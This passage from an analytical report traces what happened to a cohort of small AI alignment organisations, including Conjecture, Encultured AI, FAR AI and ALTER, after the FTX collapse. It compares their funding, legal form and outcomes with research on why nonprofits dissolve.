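ALTER's early money came from SFF and the Future Fund. SFF's later grants were much smaller, but *ALTER Israel 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports tentative funding until the end of 2028, provided ALTER finalises new grants for its basic budget. Most of the money would come from Coefficient Giving and SFF's Speculation Grants, which match other donations. Vanessa Kosoy's alignment theory programme, CORAL, has separate support until about the end of 2027, partly from two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

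ALTER is the hardest of the eight to classify. It now works mainly on AI policy and standards, with smaller projects in biosecurity, public health and the philosophy of AI. It counts as having continued under the broad standard used for the cohort, because it had a policy programme from the start and still pays Kosoy's salary. Under a stricter standard, it would count as having changed course. The distinction would matter more if funding for Kosoy's programme ended in 2027, a year before ALTER's own funding.

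PIBBSS's recorded funding came first from the LTFF, then from SFF. It is not on SFF's list for 2024, which was probably its most uncertain period, but SFF made larger grants to it in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 directory lists five PIBBSS staff, who would cost about $1 million a year. SFF's grants could have covered almost all of that cost in 2025 but little more than half in 2026, when PIBBSS would have needed other donors or savings from 2025 to keep all five.

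## Case histories of groups that changed course, merged or closed

The other six groups in the cohort are harder to follow. Conjecture's founder announced in March 2026 that the company was closing, and Encultured AI moved from alignment to healthcare in 2024. The Center for AI Safety continued but took on a good deal of advocacy. Aligned AI, Nonlinear and AI Safety Support are hard to trace in recent years, and none of them appears to have announced that it was closing.

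### Why endings are poorly recorded

A group that is closing no longer needs to attract donors, staff or readers, so it has little reason to write in public. The people who could announce the closure are usually looking for work. A sponsored project has no company or charity of its own to dissolve, so it may close without a legal filing. Its website may stay up for years after the work stops, or disappear along with any explanation posted there.

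Directories give little information about groups that closed or changed course. *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*, a guide to research groups from mid-2024 or later, lists only one defunct organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute, a well-known research centre at Oxford. It still lists Ought, the older group behind the Elicit research assistant, as active, although the team that built Elicit had left to form a separate organisation in September 2023.

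Recently edited entries can also be out of date. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* entry, last updated on 30 December 2024, still gives the company's main strategy as building a platform for alignment experiments, although Encultured had moved to healthcare that year.

Grant lists also leave out any project that ended because a funder refused it more money. The LTFF's acceptance rate implies that it turned down roughly 550 applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal and colleagues say that the fund referred two grants, worth $501,000 together, to other funders for evaluation. Most of the other refusals probably went to individuals, but some may have ended a project that had one grant and needed a second. The fund's payout report describes the successful applications, so such a project would not appear again.

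### Telling one kind of ending from another

Groups can disappear for very different reasons. For each kind of ending, the table gives the evidence that would point to it and the closest case among the groups discussed here.

| Kind of ending | Evidence that would point to it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of money | Reserves near zero, a failed appeal or a refused renewal, then layoffs | None confirmed |
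| Founders take other jobs | Leaders move to new posts at or before the end | Conjecture in 2026 |
| Planned end | An end date set at the start | Fixed-length courses, such as Redwood's MLAB bootcamp |
| Change of research opinion | A new agenda while the group still has money and staff | Conjecture in 2022 |
| Disappointing results | The organiser's own review | Refine |

A group may close both because it is short of money and because its founder leaves. A founder who sees that the money will run out in six months may accept another job in the third month, and an outsider would see only the job. Knowing the group's reserves when the founder left would help separate the two explanations, but companies and sponsored projects rarely publish them. Nobody has confirmed that any group in the cohort closed for lack of money, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that none did, because groups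 that run out of money are the least likely to leave a detailed account.

### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in London in late 2021 with a team of four and announced it the following spring. Its founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that builds large language models and releases them publicly. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Conjecture lists its investors as former GitHub head Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, Daniel Gross, Arthur Breitman, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, nearly all of it commercial investment. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the total raised as $25 million.

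Conjecture was probably less likely to have to return Bankman-Fried's investment than a grant, because he received a stake in the company in exchange. If that stake passed to creditors, they could sell it while Conjecture kept the cash. Creditors could still argue that he had overpaid, but that is harder to prove than that a donor got nothing in return for a grant. FTX's collapse did remove an investor who might have funded a later round.

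From March to November 2022, Conjecture worked on interpretability, alignment theory and how researchers can make progress on a problem they cannot yet observe directly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned from its internal calculations, which is difficult partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Conjecture's staff tested sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a network's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Two other staff members, who published under a shared pseudonym, described a language model as a simulator that can imitate many characters or processes depending on the text it has to continue.

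In November 2022 the company turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems of limited scope that reason in steps resembling human thought. It hoped that people could follow these systems' reasoning and that the systems would still compete with the most advanced models.

Conjecture's switch to a new agenda looks like a change of research opinion. Its leaders said they were much more excited about the new agenda. Reviewing their first months, they also concluded that they had put too much into the simulator work, because experienced researchers with their own intuitions about language models had not found it helpful. The switch came in the same month as FTX's collapse, but Conjecture had raised its $10 million that year and gave research reasons for the switch.

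The switch led some researchers to leave the company. The two researchers behind the simulator work left in late 2022, and several interpretability researchers left after the switch, including Lee Sharkey, who had led the work on sparse autoencoders. The company still had at least 22 employees in 2023, about as many as in August 2022.

This switch does not count as a change of course because Conjecture was still doing alignment research. Its commercial work is stronger evidence of one. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription service for consumers, and by one outside estimate that year, about a third of its staff worked on products. Its investors expected a return, a pressure that grant-funded groups in the cohort did not face. But Conjecture still described alignment as its purpose, so the products alone do not change its classification.

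Outsiders could not easily judge how the new agenda was going because Conjecture restricted information that it thought might speed up dangerous AI development. It withheld details of its plan for cognitive emulation and kept projects separate even inside the company. Because Conjecture was a private company, there was also much less public evidence of its financial health than there would have been for a charity, which would have had to publish its spending and reserves.

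Its leaders meanwhile spent more time on public argument about AI. In March 2023 Leahy called for a pause in the training of the most powerful systems, and that November he spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit. On LessWrong, he, Alfour and three others announced *The Compendium*, a collection of arguments about the risks of advanced AI. The company still planned technical work, and Leahy also posted a roadmap there for "2025 and beyond".

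In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was closing and that he was leaving to become US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI. He had already advised ControlAI. Because he announced the two together, Conjecture fits best among the groups whose founders took other jobs. It would count as a merger only if the rest of the staff and the research programme also moved to ControlAI. Conjecture was one of the six groups from the 2022 survey that directories still listed in September 2025.

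Money may have contributed. At about $300,000 per employee, twice Conjecture's estimated median salary, a staff of 22 would cost $6.6 million a year. The $10 million from 2022 would have lasted about 18 months, so Conjecture needed the later investment to survive past 2023. If the company had spent at that rate since its launch, the full $25 million would have lasted about three years and nine months, until early 2026.

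The match with the closing date is striking but could easily be a coincidence. Conjecture was smaller at the start, the 2025 directory lists only ten people doing technical safety work there, and its products may have brought in some revenue. Each of these would have made its money last longer.

In 2023 Conjecture was the London fiscal sponsor of both MATS and ARENA, a training programme for people entering technical AI safety. If its closure had come then, both would have needed another organisation to hold their money and pay their staff.

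### Refine

Refine was an incubator that Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture in 2022. Shimi wanted people who would develop original agendas and become independent researchers in alignment theory. Most training programmes in the field instead pair newcomers with an established researcher and that researcher's agenda.

The programme did not achieve this, according to Shimi's own retrospective, and he moved on to other projects. He kept working with Conjecture's founders, co-writing *The Compendium* with them.

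Refine is outside the cohort because it was part of a company, but its ending is one of the few for which the organiser published an assessment. The organiser, Shimi, gave its results as the reason for ending it, and its host had just raised $10 million. The ending is easy to mistake for a financial failure because FTX collapsed the same year.

Conjecture's survival probably made it easier for Shimi to write his retrospective. He still had colleagues and a platform, and a frank review of one programme did not threaten the company. The head of a three-person charity who writes a similar review is describing the failure of the whole organisation, possibly while asking the donors who funded it to support the next one.

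### Encultured AI

Encultured AI began as a video game company. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded it with Nick Hay and Jaan Tallinn, according to *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*

Encultured is unusual in the cohort because Tallinn is one of its founders. He is also the main donor to SFF, which Critch advises as a volunteer. Encultured does not appear on SFF's list of grants, but this is not evidence that it was short of money, because Tallinn could have supported it directly as an owner. The amount he or anyone else invested is not public.

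In its August 2022 announcement, Encultured AI described how a game could help with alignment. Researchers could test an experimental AI among players who were having fun in many different ways. If the AI spoiled the game by wrecking things players had built, or by changing their culture in ways they disliked, that would be a good reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. If the game became popular enough, the company could challenge leading AI laboratories to build a system that played in a way humans ended up endorsing.

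The plan was commercially attractive because the company would earn more by making a game that people enjoyed, and more players would also make a better test. But one reader pointed out that the game could fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few people liking it, even if the AI research went well, and suggested adding an AI to an existing game such as Minecraft. Another reader thought the risk was lower because the team included an experienced professional game developer, Brandon Reinhart.

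The founders expected to stay with the project for a long time. They wrote that more and more researchers, inside and outside the company, would move to work on safety through its platform "over the next decade or so". They also promised to keep the product useful for experiments however it developed.

Encultured worked on its game from 2022 to 2023 and moved to healthcare uses of AI in 2024. It presented the move as a broader application of its original idea, explaining that its immediate goal had always been research on human–AI interaction that would "ultimately benefit humanity well beyond the entertainment sector", and that it had since considered healthcare. In that explanation, Encultured did not say whether the game had failed to attract players or investors.

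By April 2026 Encultured was doing business as HealthcareAgents, according to Andrew Critch's personal website. He listed theMultiplicity.ai alongside those two names. He was still Encultured's full-time chief executive and worked about one day a week at Berkeley.

Encultured is the clearest case in the cohort of a group that changed course. It had proposed to support alignment research by building a testing ground for other people's AI systems, but it is now a healthcare company and is no longer building one. It arguably still has a safety purpose, since LessWrong's entry describes it as a public benefit corporation (a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit) that works to make AI "safer and healthier" for people. The business appears to have survived, with the same chief executive.

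### The Language Model Safety Fund

The Language Model Safety Fund received $582,000 from SFF in the first half of 2022 but does not appear under that name in SFF's later grant lists. It almost certainly became part of FAR AI.

The best evidence that the Language Model Safety Fund became the Fund for Alignment Research, FAR AI's original name, is one grant listed under both names. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists $425,800 to the Language Model Safety Fund for Ethan Perez's team of four engineers. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, lists the same amount, purpose and leader, but with the Fund for Alignment Research as the recipient. Two separate grants are very unlikely to match this closely. Someone at Open Philanthropy probably updated the recipient's name on one site but not the other.

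The grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund went through FAR AI's fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy later gave the Fund for Alignment Research $463,693 over 18 months for Perez's projects, and said the grant followed its October 2021 support. That support came nine months before *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)* (Gleave, 2022) advertised for research engineers and communication specialists to work with AI safety researchers.

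The Language Model Safety Fund may have merged with FAR AI or only changed its name to FAR AI. It may have been only the name of Perez's project under a sponsor, not an organisation that could merge with another. Adam Gleave and his colleagues could have expanded that project into FAR AI, or they could have started FAR AI separately and brought Perez's team in. The funders' records fit either history. A change of name is the simpler explanation, since there is no sign that the two ever operated side by side as separate organisations.

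The Language Model Safety Fund is not a closure and should not count as a separate group in the cohort. It raised just over $1 million, which paid for the start of a group that has lasted. Counting it separately would make it look like a serious failure, because the project disappeared within about a year. At $200,000 a person, the $425,800 would have employed Perez's four engineers for about six months, and SFF's grant would have employed them for almost nine more.

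Perez's work still had its own funding after the change. The later Open Philanthropy grant was about $309,000 a year, enough for one or two people. That is a tiny part of FAR AI's present budget, since the group obtained more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The cohort has no confirmed mergers, but several groups split. For example, METR left ARC, and Constellation separated from Redwood.

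### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety began with research, benchmarks and courses for machine-learning researchers, and now also campaigns. In May 2023 it organised the Statement on AI Risk, in which hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By 2025 about half of its ten staff worked outside technical research.

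In November 2023, Gavin put the whole organisation's resources at about $10.6 million, so lack of money does not explain why it added advocacy.

The center kept its research programme. It runs a computing cluster for other people's safety research and has developed several widely used tests of AI systems.

### Aligned AI, Nonlinear and AI Safety Support

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI to work on what they call concept extrapolation. For example, a system trained to make people happy using pictures in which every happy person is smiling could learn to value either happiness or only smiles, because its training would reward both equally. The difference would appear when it met someone who was smiling while in pain. Aligned AI studied how a system could notice such a change in its situation and extend its goal as people intended.

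Aligned AI's only recorded grant from the four main funders was $33,762 from the LTFF, enough to pay two people for about a month at $200,000 a year each. The company must therefore have had other support, perhaps from investors, customers or its founders.

Aligned AI appears to have continued to 2025, though the evidence is weaker than for any of the eight groups in the previous section. It had about two staff in 2025, and may never have grown, or may have grown and shrunk again. A company of two can become inactive if one founder takes another job, and it might not need to lay off anyone or tell a donor.

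Kat Woods introduced Nonlinear on 18 March 2021 as an organisation for AI safety research, incubation and funding, which supports including it in the cohort. By July 2022 it had received nearly $600,000 from SFF and $250,000 from the FTX Future Fund, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the group. The FTX grant brings the cohort's known Future Fund total to about $8.6 million across six groups.

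Together the two grants would have paid four people for about a year. Rethink Charity USA received the SFF grant on Nonlinear's behalf. If the charity also held the Future Fund's $250,000, FTX's creditors could have made a claim against it, as they did against Lightcone's sponsor.

SFF has not listed a grant to Nonlinear since 2022, but this does not show that the group closed. A directory of technical research could also reasonably leave out a group that mainly ran prizes. Prize work is intermittent, so a group between prizes can look the same from outside as one that has stopped awarding them. Nonlinear does not appear to have published a reason for the gap in its funding, and it is unclear whether the group has closed.

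AI Safety Support had less money of its own than its place in the grant records suggests. Its recorded grants from SFF, the Future Fund and the LTFF for its own work total at most $480,000, enough to fund two people for about 14 months.

The $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy sent the fiscal sponsor in November 2022 was for MATS. A sponsor's income can therefore drop sharply when a project moves to another host, even though the sponsor's own programme loses only the fee. A reader of the accounts could mistake this drop for a collapse.

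The four funders have no recorded grants to AI Safety Support for its own work after the Future Fund's award. Its health coaching and career help may have ended, moved to another organisation or continued on a small scale. The group does not appear to have announced any of these outcomes, so its fate is also unclear.

### Other names that vanished

Some groups in the 2022 sources that later disappeared are outside the cohort or have only one entry, but they show how easily an outsider could mistake a change for a closure.

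Ought is missing from the 2025 directory, but its main project carried on at Elicit, which split off as a separate organisation in September 2023. Elicit kept the stated aim of helping people reason better by using AI, and it continued to favour systems that people could supervise step by step.

The fate of Cavendish Labs is less clear. In 2023 Gavin listed it with ARC Evals, DeepMind and Apollo Research among the groups testing what AI models could do. He estimated that about 50 people did such work outside ARC, but did not say how many were at Cavendish. The 2025 directory does not list Cavendish among the organisations founded in 2021 or 2022. The compiler may have missed it, or the group may have closed or moved to other work. It does not appear to have published a closing statement.

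In March 2022, Jessica Cooper received LTFF money to trial a London organisation, which left even less behind. Closing after the trial would have been consistent with the plan. At $200,000 a person per year, her grant would have paid one person for about 14 months, or two people until roughly the time FTX failed. Extending the trial then would have meant asking for a second grant just as the LTFF raised its standard. Whether she tried is not clear from the grant alone.

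## What separated the groups that continued from the rest

Nine of the cohort's 14 groups have clearly continued. Aligned AI probably has too, Encultured AI changed course, and Conjecture closed. It is unclear what happened to Nonlinear and AI Safety Support. Any explanation of why some groups continued therefore rests on comparing nine groups with five, three of which have uncertain outcomes.

### The groups side by side

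In the table below, the Future Fund column gives the fund's share of the grants on record up to the collapse. "None" means that no grant is on record, though a fiscal sponsor could have received one. The number of funders is a minimum. A large grant is at least $250,000, roughly Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant. A question mark means unknown, and an asterisk marks weaker documentation.

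| Group | Future Fund share | Funders by Nov 2022 | Staff in 2022 | Legal form | Work | First large grant afterwards | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | None | 2 | 12–15 researchers | Charity | Experiments on models | $1.1M, SFF, early 2023 | Continued |
| ARC | 25–83% | 2 | 3 researchers | Charity | Theory, evaluations | $1.25M, Open Philanthropy, Nov 2022 | Continued |
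| FAR AI | None | 2 | about 9 | Charity from Oct 2022 | Experiments | $0.5M, SFF, late 2022 | Continued |
| MATS | None | 2 | ? | Sponsored project | Training | $1.5M, Open Philanthropy, Nov 2022 | Continued |
| Epoch AI | None | ? | ? | Sponsored project* | Forecasting | $6.9M, Open Philanthropy, Apr 2023 | Continued |
| PIBBSS | None | 1 | ? | Sponsored project* | Training | $1.0M, SFF, 2025 | Continued |
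| Apart Research | All on record ($95,000) | 1 | ? | ? | Contests, training | $0.3M, SFF, 2024 | Continued |
| ALTER | 44% | 2 | ? | Charity* | Theory, policy | ? | Continued |
| Center for AI Safety | All on record ($6.5M) | 1 | 7–10 | Charity | Research, courses | $4.0M, Open Philanthropy, Apr 2023 | Continued |
| Aligned AI | None | 1 | 2–5 researchers | Company* | Theory | None on record | Probably continued |
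| Encultured AI | None | ? | about 3 | Company* | Game for testing AI | None on record | Changed course |
| Conjecture | None (Bankman-Fried invested) | 7 investors | about 20 | Company | Model internals | Further investment, date ? | Closed in 2026 |
| Nonlinear | 29% | 2 | ? | ? | Prizes | None on record | Unclear |
| AI Safety Support | 42% | 3 | ? | Charity* | Help for newcomers | None for its own work | Unclear |

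Half of the staff figures are missing, so the table can't show whether size mattered. Of the seven groups with figures, only the largest, Conjecture, closed.

### Dependence on the Future Fund

The table gives little evidence that groups that relied less on the Future Fund were safer when it failed. Four of the six groups with Future Fund money on record continued (67%), as did five of the eight without any (63%). The Center for AI Safety received by far the most from the fund and continued. ALTER also continued, though it relied on the fund more heavily than Nonlinear did.

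The explanation fits the data better if the three companies, which could raise money from investors, are left out. Among the remaining groups, all five with no Future Fund grant on record continued, compared with four of the six that had one. But this difference comes entirely from Nonlinear and AI Safety Support, and either may still be operating.

ARC's history suggests that finding a replacement for lost funding mattered more than the loss itself. The $1.25 million from FTX was about a quarter of everything ARC raised in 2021 and 2022, but 83% of the grants on record before FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy lists $265,000 for ARC before the collapse and a grant of exactly $1.25 million in November 2022. ARC has said that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. The matching amounts suggest that Open Philanthropy replaced the FTX grant almost at once, though the timing alone could be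 a coincidence.

### Several funders

A group with several funders can lose one and still pay its staff. The Center for AI Safety, for example, lost its FTX funding in 2022, and by late 2024 it was reportedly getting nothing from Open Philanthropy either, but an SFF round that year gave it $1.1 million and its separate Action Fund $1.6 million. FAR AI likewise survived a steep fall in its SFF grants in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *General Support*, an automatically compiled page, lists a grant of $646,000 to FAR AI in January 2024.

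The number of funders in November 2022 does not predict survival. AI Safety Support had three funders on record, the most of any group except Conjecture, and whether it continued is unclear. PIBBSS, Apart and the Center for AI Safety each had one and continued. These counts are minimums, because some donors may not have published their gifts.

Counting funders also ignores the money they share, such as Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes $203,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, $166,000 of it from Dustin Moskovitz and $37,000 from Jaan Tallinn.

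Funders can also run short of money at the same time. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Holden Karnofsky attributed Open Philanthropy's higher standard for grants to the extra demand after FTX failed and to the fall in the stock of Meta, the company behind the Moskovitz fortune. A group with grants from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the Future Fund saw all three get into difficulty within a few months of each other.

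### What studies of other nonprofits find

Research on nonprofits in general has much larger samples. Lu, Shon and Zhang (2019), in *How Do Nonprofits Fail*, followed 272,729 American charities from 2005 to 2015. They counted a charity as dissolved if it filed no tax return for three years in a row, lost its tax-exempt status and never regained it. By this measure, 9,663 (3.5%) dissolved.

The study measured how evenly a charity's income was spread over four types: contributions, fees for services, investment income and everything else. If *r* is the share from each type, the index is (1 − Σ*r*²) / (1 − 1/4). It is 0 when all the money is of one type and 1 when each type supplies a quarter. With a charity's age, assets, debts, location and other measured traits held constant, going from 0 to 1 reduced the estimated yearly risk of dissolving by about 40%.

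Most charities could not expect an effect that large. A group that gets 90% of its income from grants and 10% from fees scores 0.24, which corresponds to a risk about 11% lower than if it relied on grants alone. More importantly, the index measures the mix of income types, so a group funded entirely by grants from four foundations scores zero. The finding is therefore better evidence for selling a service or building an endowment than for applying to more funders, the one option most of the cohort could realistically pursue.

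Lu and colleagues also found that charities earning more than half their income from fees had about a 6% lower risk of dissolving. Younger and smaller charities dissolved more often, which is discouraging for groups less than two years old. They describe all these results as correlations, and a well-run charity may find it easier to attract new kinds of income and to survive. They also removed almost half of the charities left after earlier checks because the data were incomplete or clearly wrong, which may have excluded many of the weakest charities. They published a journal version as *Understanding the dissolution of nonprofit organizations* (2020).

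Other studies conflict on whether diversifying income helps. *Does Revenue Diversification Predict Financial Vulnerability Among Non-governmental Organizations in sub-Saharan Africa* surveyed 170 non-governmental organisations online and found that those with four or more types of income had an 87% lower probability of being financially vulnerable. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* used tax data on 11,335 emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversifying made their finances worse. Neither result is about closure, and a charity can survive for years in poor financial health.

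*Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports research in which an institution's size mattered more for stability than the variety of its income. Choi's dissertation, which covers 2004 to 2012, found that diversification steadied nonprofits' income in ordinary years but did less during the 2008 recession. Alignment groups faced a similar situation in late 2022, when several funders were short of money at once.

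Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* draws on ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager's review of decades of research on revenue diversification, which found that it sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. Each new source brings applications, reports and restrictions, and people may give less to a group that already seems to have enough money. For a group of five, a fourth funder could easily take up several weeks of a researcher's time each year.

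### Runway

Redwood is the clearest example of reserves helping a group continue. At the end of 2022 it had enough money for about ten months of spending, which gave it time to cut costs sharply and move to a new research agenda without an emergency appeal. But Conjecture closed in 2026 despite raising enough in 2022 for about 18 months, and Apart continued even though its only grant on record would have paid one person for less than six months.

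A short runway can also be a sign of confidence. ARC's leaders let theirs shrink in 2023, probably because they expected more grants.

Park, Shon and Lu (2022), in *Predicting Organizational Mortality*, found that nonprofits with higher solvency, profitability and margin were less likely to dissolve, but that liquidity did not predict dissolution. Solvency broadly means having more assets than debts, and profitability and margin measure whether income exceeds costs. Liquidity, the cash available for bills due soon, is the closest of the four to runway. This evidence suggests that money in the bank protects a group less than covering its costs every year, which few groups in the cohort could do without continued grants.

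### Work that funders wanted more of

After 2022, donors gave large sums for training researchers, evaluating AI models and forecasting AI progress. MATS, Apart, PIBBSS, Epoch AI and ARC mainly did this work or became known for it, and all five continued. Of the other nine groups, four clearly continued.

ARC's two programmes offer an unusually direct comparison because the same charity ran both and had lost its FTX grant. The evaluations team, now METR, has more than 30 staff, while the theory team has five researchers. Demand from funders seems to explain much of the difference in growth, though theory also needs fewer people and less computing power.

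This does not explain which groups survived, since the theory team lasted too. Vanessa Kosoy's theory programme at ALTER also continued, with British government support, although Open Philanthropy had reportedly decided by late 2024 that most work of that kind fell below its standard. Conversely, AI Safety Support helped newcomers enter the field but still became hard to trace.

This explanation may also be circular, because the main evidence that funders wanted evaluations or forecasting is that they paid for them. A fair test would compare funders' priorities from before November 2022, such as an internal ranking of research areas, with the number of groups in each area that lasted.

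### Charities and companies

None of the cohort's three companies has clearly continued, while nine of the other 11 groups have. Companies had less access to SFF's grants until late 2023, and their investors expected a return.

If survival were unrelated to legal form, all three companies would fall among the five doubtful cases about 3% of the time. But counting Aligned AI as a survivor raises the chance of a pattern at least as strong to about 18%, so the result depends on whether that two-person company is still working. Testing six explanations also makes an accidental match more likely. If none were true and the tests were independent, at least one would look this convincing about 15% of the time.

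Conjecture raised more money than most of the charities, and Encultured still operates as a business. Being a company probably made it easier to stop doing alignment research, because customers could replace donors, but there is little evidence in this cohort that it made closure more likely.

All three sponsored projects in the table continued, even though they depended on another organisation. One of them, PIBBSS, now seems to help other projects. Principles of Intelligence, almost certainly PIBBSS under a newer name, is the charity that receives the Agent Foundations Field Network's grant.

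### Founders with other offers

Alignment researchers at small groups can earn more elsewhere. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates median salaries of $360,000 at Anthropic and $290,000 at OpenAI, compared with $150,000 at Conjecture. Such an offer is harder to refuse when a grant has three months left, so short runways and outside offers may reinforce each other.

Conjecture is the only group whose closure clearly coincided with its founder taking another job. The founder, Connor Leahy, went to a campaigning charity. None of the endings on record followed a founder's move to an AI company. ARC survived Paul Christiano's time in the US government because Jacob Hilton could run it.

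Outside offers could still explain the unclear cases, since a very small group can end without any announcement when its members accept such offers. There would then be the least evidence about the groups where outside offers mattered most.

### Too few groups, and too few closures

The cohort has fewer unsuccessful groups than proposed explanations for why the others continued, and only one confirmed closure. If having several funders cut the risk of closure by 40%, the largest effect in Lu and colleagues' study, it would take about 120 closures to detect the effect four times out of five. This figure comes from a standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size, 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.6)².

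Unrecorded closures could reverse some of the comparisons. If three small, forgotten groups had Future Fund grants and closed, the survival rate among recipients would fall from 67% to 44%, below the 63% for the rest. Records of closures are also scarce for charities outside AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *For Some Charities, Shutting Down Helps Protect Their Legacies* reports that many charities close without giving up their tax-exempt status or telling state regulators. In surveys over two years, 8% of charities said they were in imminent danger of closing for financial reasons, but there were no data on how many did.

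### Did grants cause survival, or follow promise?

Six of the nine continuing groups received a large grant on record by the middle of 2023. Of the other five groups, only Conjecture is known to have raised large sums afterwards, and its money came from investors. The new grants may not be why the six survived, since the funders may have picked the groups most likely to last anyway.

Comparing the survival rates of funded and unfunded groups can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose six of 11 groups are strong, with a 90% chance of surviving, and five are weak, with a 30% chance, and that grants have no effect on either. A funder with good judgement gives money to five of the strong groups. On average, 90% of the funded groups survive, compared with 40% of the other six, so the grants seem to more than double survival.

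Open Philanthropy tried to pick the best groups. To set its new standard, its staff ranked past grants, both their own and those of the FTX funders, and divided them into tiers. They then estimated how much they could spend each year if the money was to last 20 to 50 years, and used a good deal of intuition to choose a cut-off. Groups that received grants after this had therefore already been judged promising. But ARC's replacement grant came so quickly that Open Philanthropy probably relied on what it already knew about the group, including through Karnofsky's seat on ARC's board.

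Both accounts could be true of the same group. Epoch AI, for example, may well have looked excellent in early 2023 and still have needed $6.9 million to employ about 25 people. Grants probably explain the groups' size better than their survival, since even a promising group cannot hire without money.

Funders hold information that could separate the two:

- Open Philanthropy could compare groups just above its cut-off with groups just below it. They would have been about equally promising, so a large difference in survival would point to the money.
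- The LTFF put roughly the weakest 40% of its acceptable grants on hold in 2023. It could compare applicants who waited with similar ones from 2022 who did not.
- SFF's panels change between rounds. A group that lost its grant because its main supporter left the panel did not become less promising, so its later history would be informative.
- FTX's estate could show which grants the Future Fund had agreed to but not paid by 11 November. Recipients just before and just after the payments stopped probably differed mainly in luck.

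### Where the sources agree and clash

Grant lists, directories and the groups' own accounts largely agree about the better-known groups. All three show ARC splitting in two and FAR AI growing. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the sources are not independent. A member of MATS shared data with the compiler of the 2025 directory, and Coefficient Giving paid for one of the yearly reviews.

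The sources disagree mostly about smaller groups. For example, the 2025 directory omits ALTER but lists Kosoy's ALTER-funded programme, CORAL, as a separate organisation with two staff and a founding date of 2017.

Some discrepancies come from poor citations. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* says that ARC returned its grant and that FTX paid the Center for AI Safety. In April 2026, the site's automatic check marked both claims as unsupported by the cited page. The claims were correct but poorly cited, since ARC's own statement supports the first and reports of FTX's court filing support the second.

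When sources disagree about whether a group still exists, the group's own recent work is the best evidence. Grant lists are better evidence of how much funding a group received, unless the listed recipient was holding the money for someone else.

### Harmful loss or useful selection

People who regret the closures and near-closures point out that alignment is a small field and that a working team takes years to build. *An Overview* estimated that Conjecture had between five and 15 people working on AI safety, and that their work would have cost a charity $1.2 million to $5.5 million a year. If such a team disperses, what its members learned together may be lost even if they all find jobs. FTX's failure also hurt groups according to when their money was due rather than how good their research was.

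Others see the cohort as a set of experiments, many of which should end. The Future Fund treated its first year as a trial. Ending a project frees its staff and money for better ones, and its ideas can outlast it. *An Overview* credits Conjecture with the popular idea of language models as simulators, which remained in use after the researchers who developed it left. Bob Ottenhoff, then head of the charity-information service GuideStar, warned in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that nonprofits that put off closing risk being "hollowed out".

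The cohort's known losses are small compared with the field, which grew from about 300 technical staff in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Even if all of Conjecture's safety researchers had left the field, they would have been at most 2.5% of the later total. The more serious harm may have been to independent researchers and projects that never became organisations, because they depended on small grants and left few traces. The headcounts also do not show whether the people who left were unusually good.

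To show that attrition was harmful, someone would need to follow the former staff of closed or shrunken groups for at least two years and find that many left alignment research or produced much less. The case would be stronger if groups that lost funding through bad luck did worse than similar groups that received their grants on time.

Showing that the closures were a useful form of selection requires judgements of quality made before the collapse. The Future Fund's reviewers scored more than 1,700 applications from early 2022, and Open Philanthropy's tiers cover many past grants. The closures would look like selection if the projects that ended had mostly received low scores and their staff went on to work that independent reviewers rated more highly. If scores had little to do with which projects ended, survival would look more like an accident of which donor each group had.
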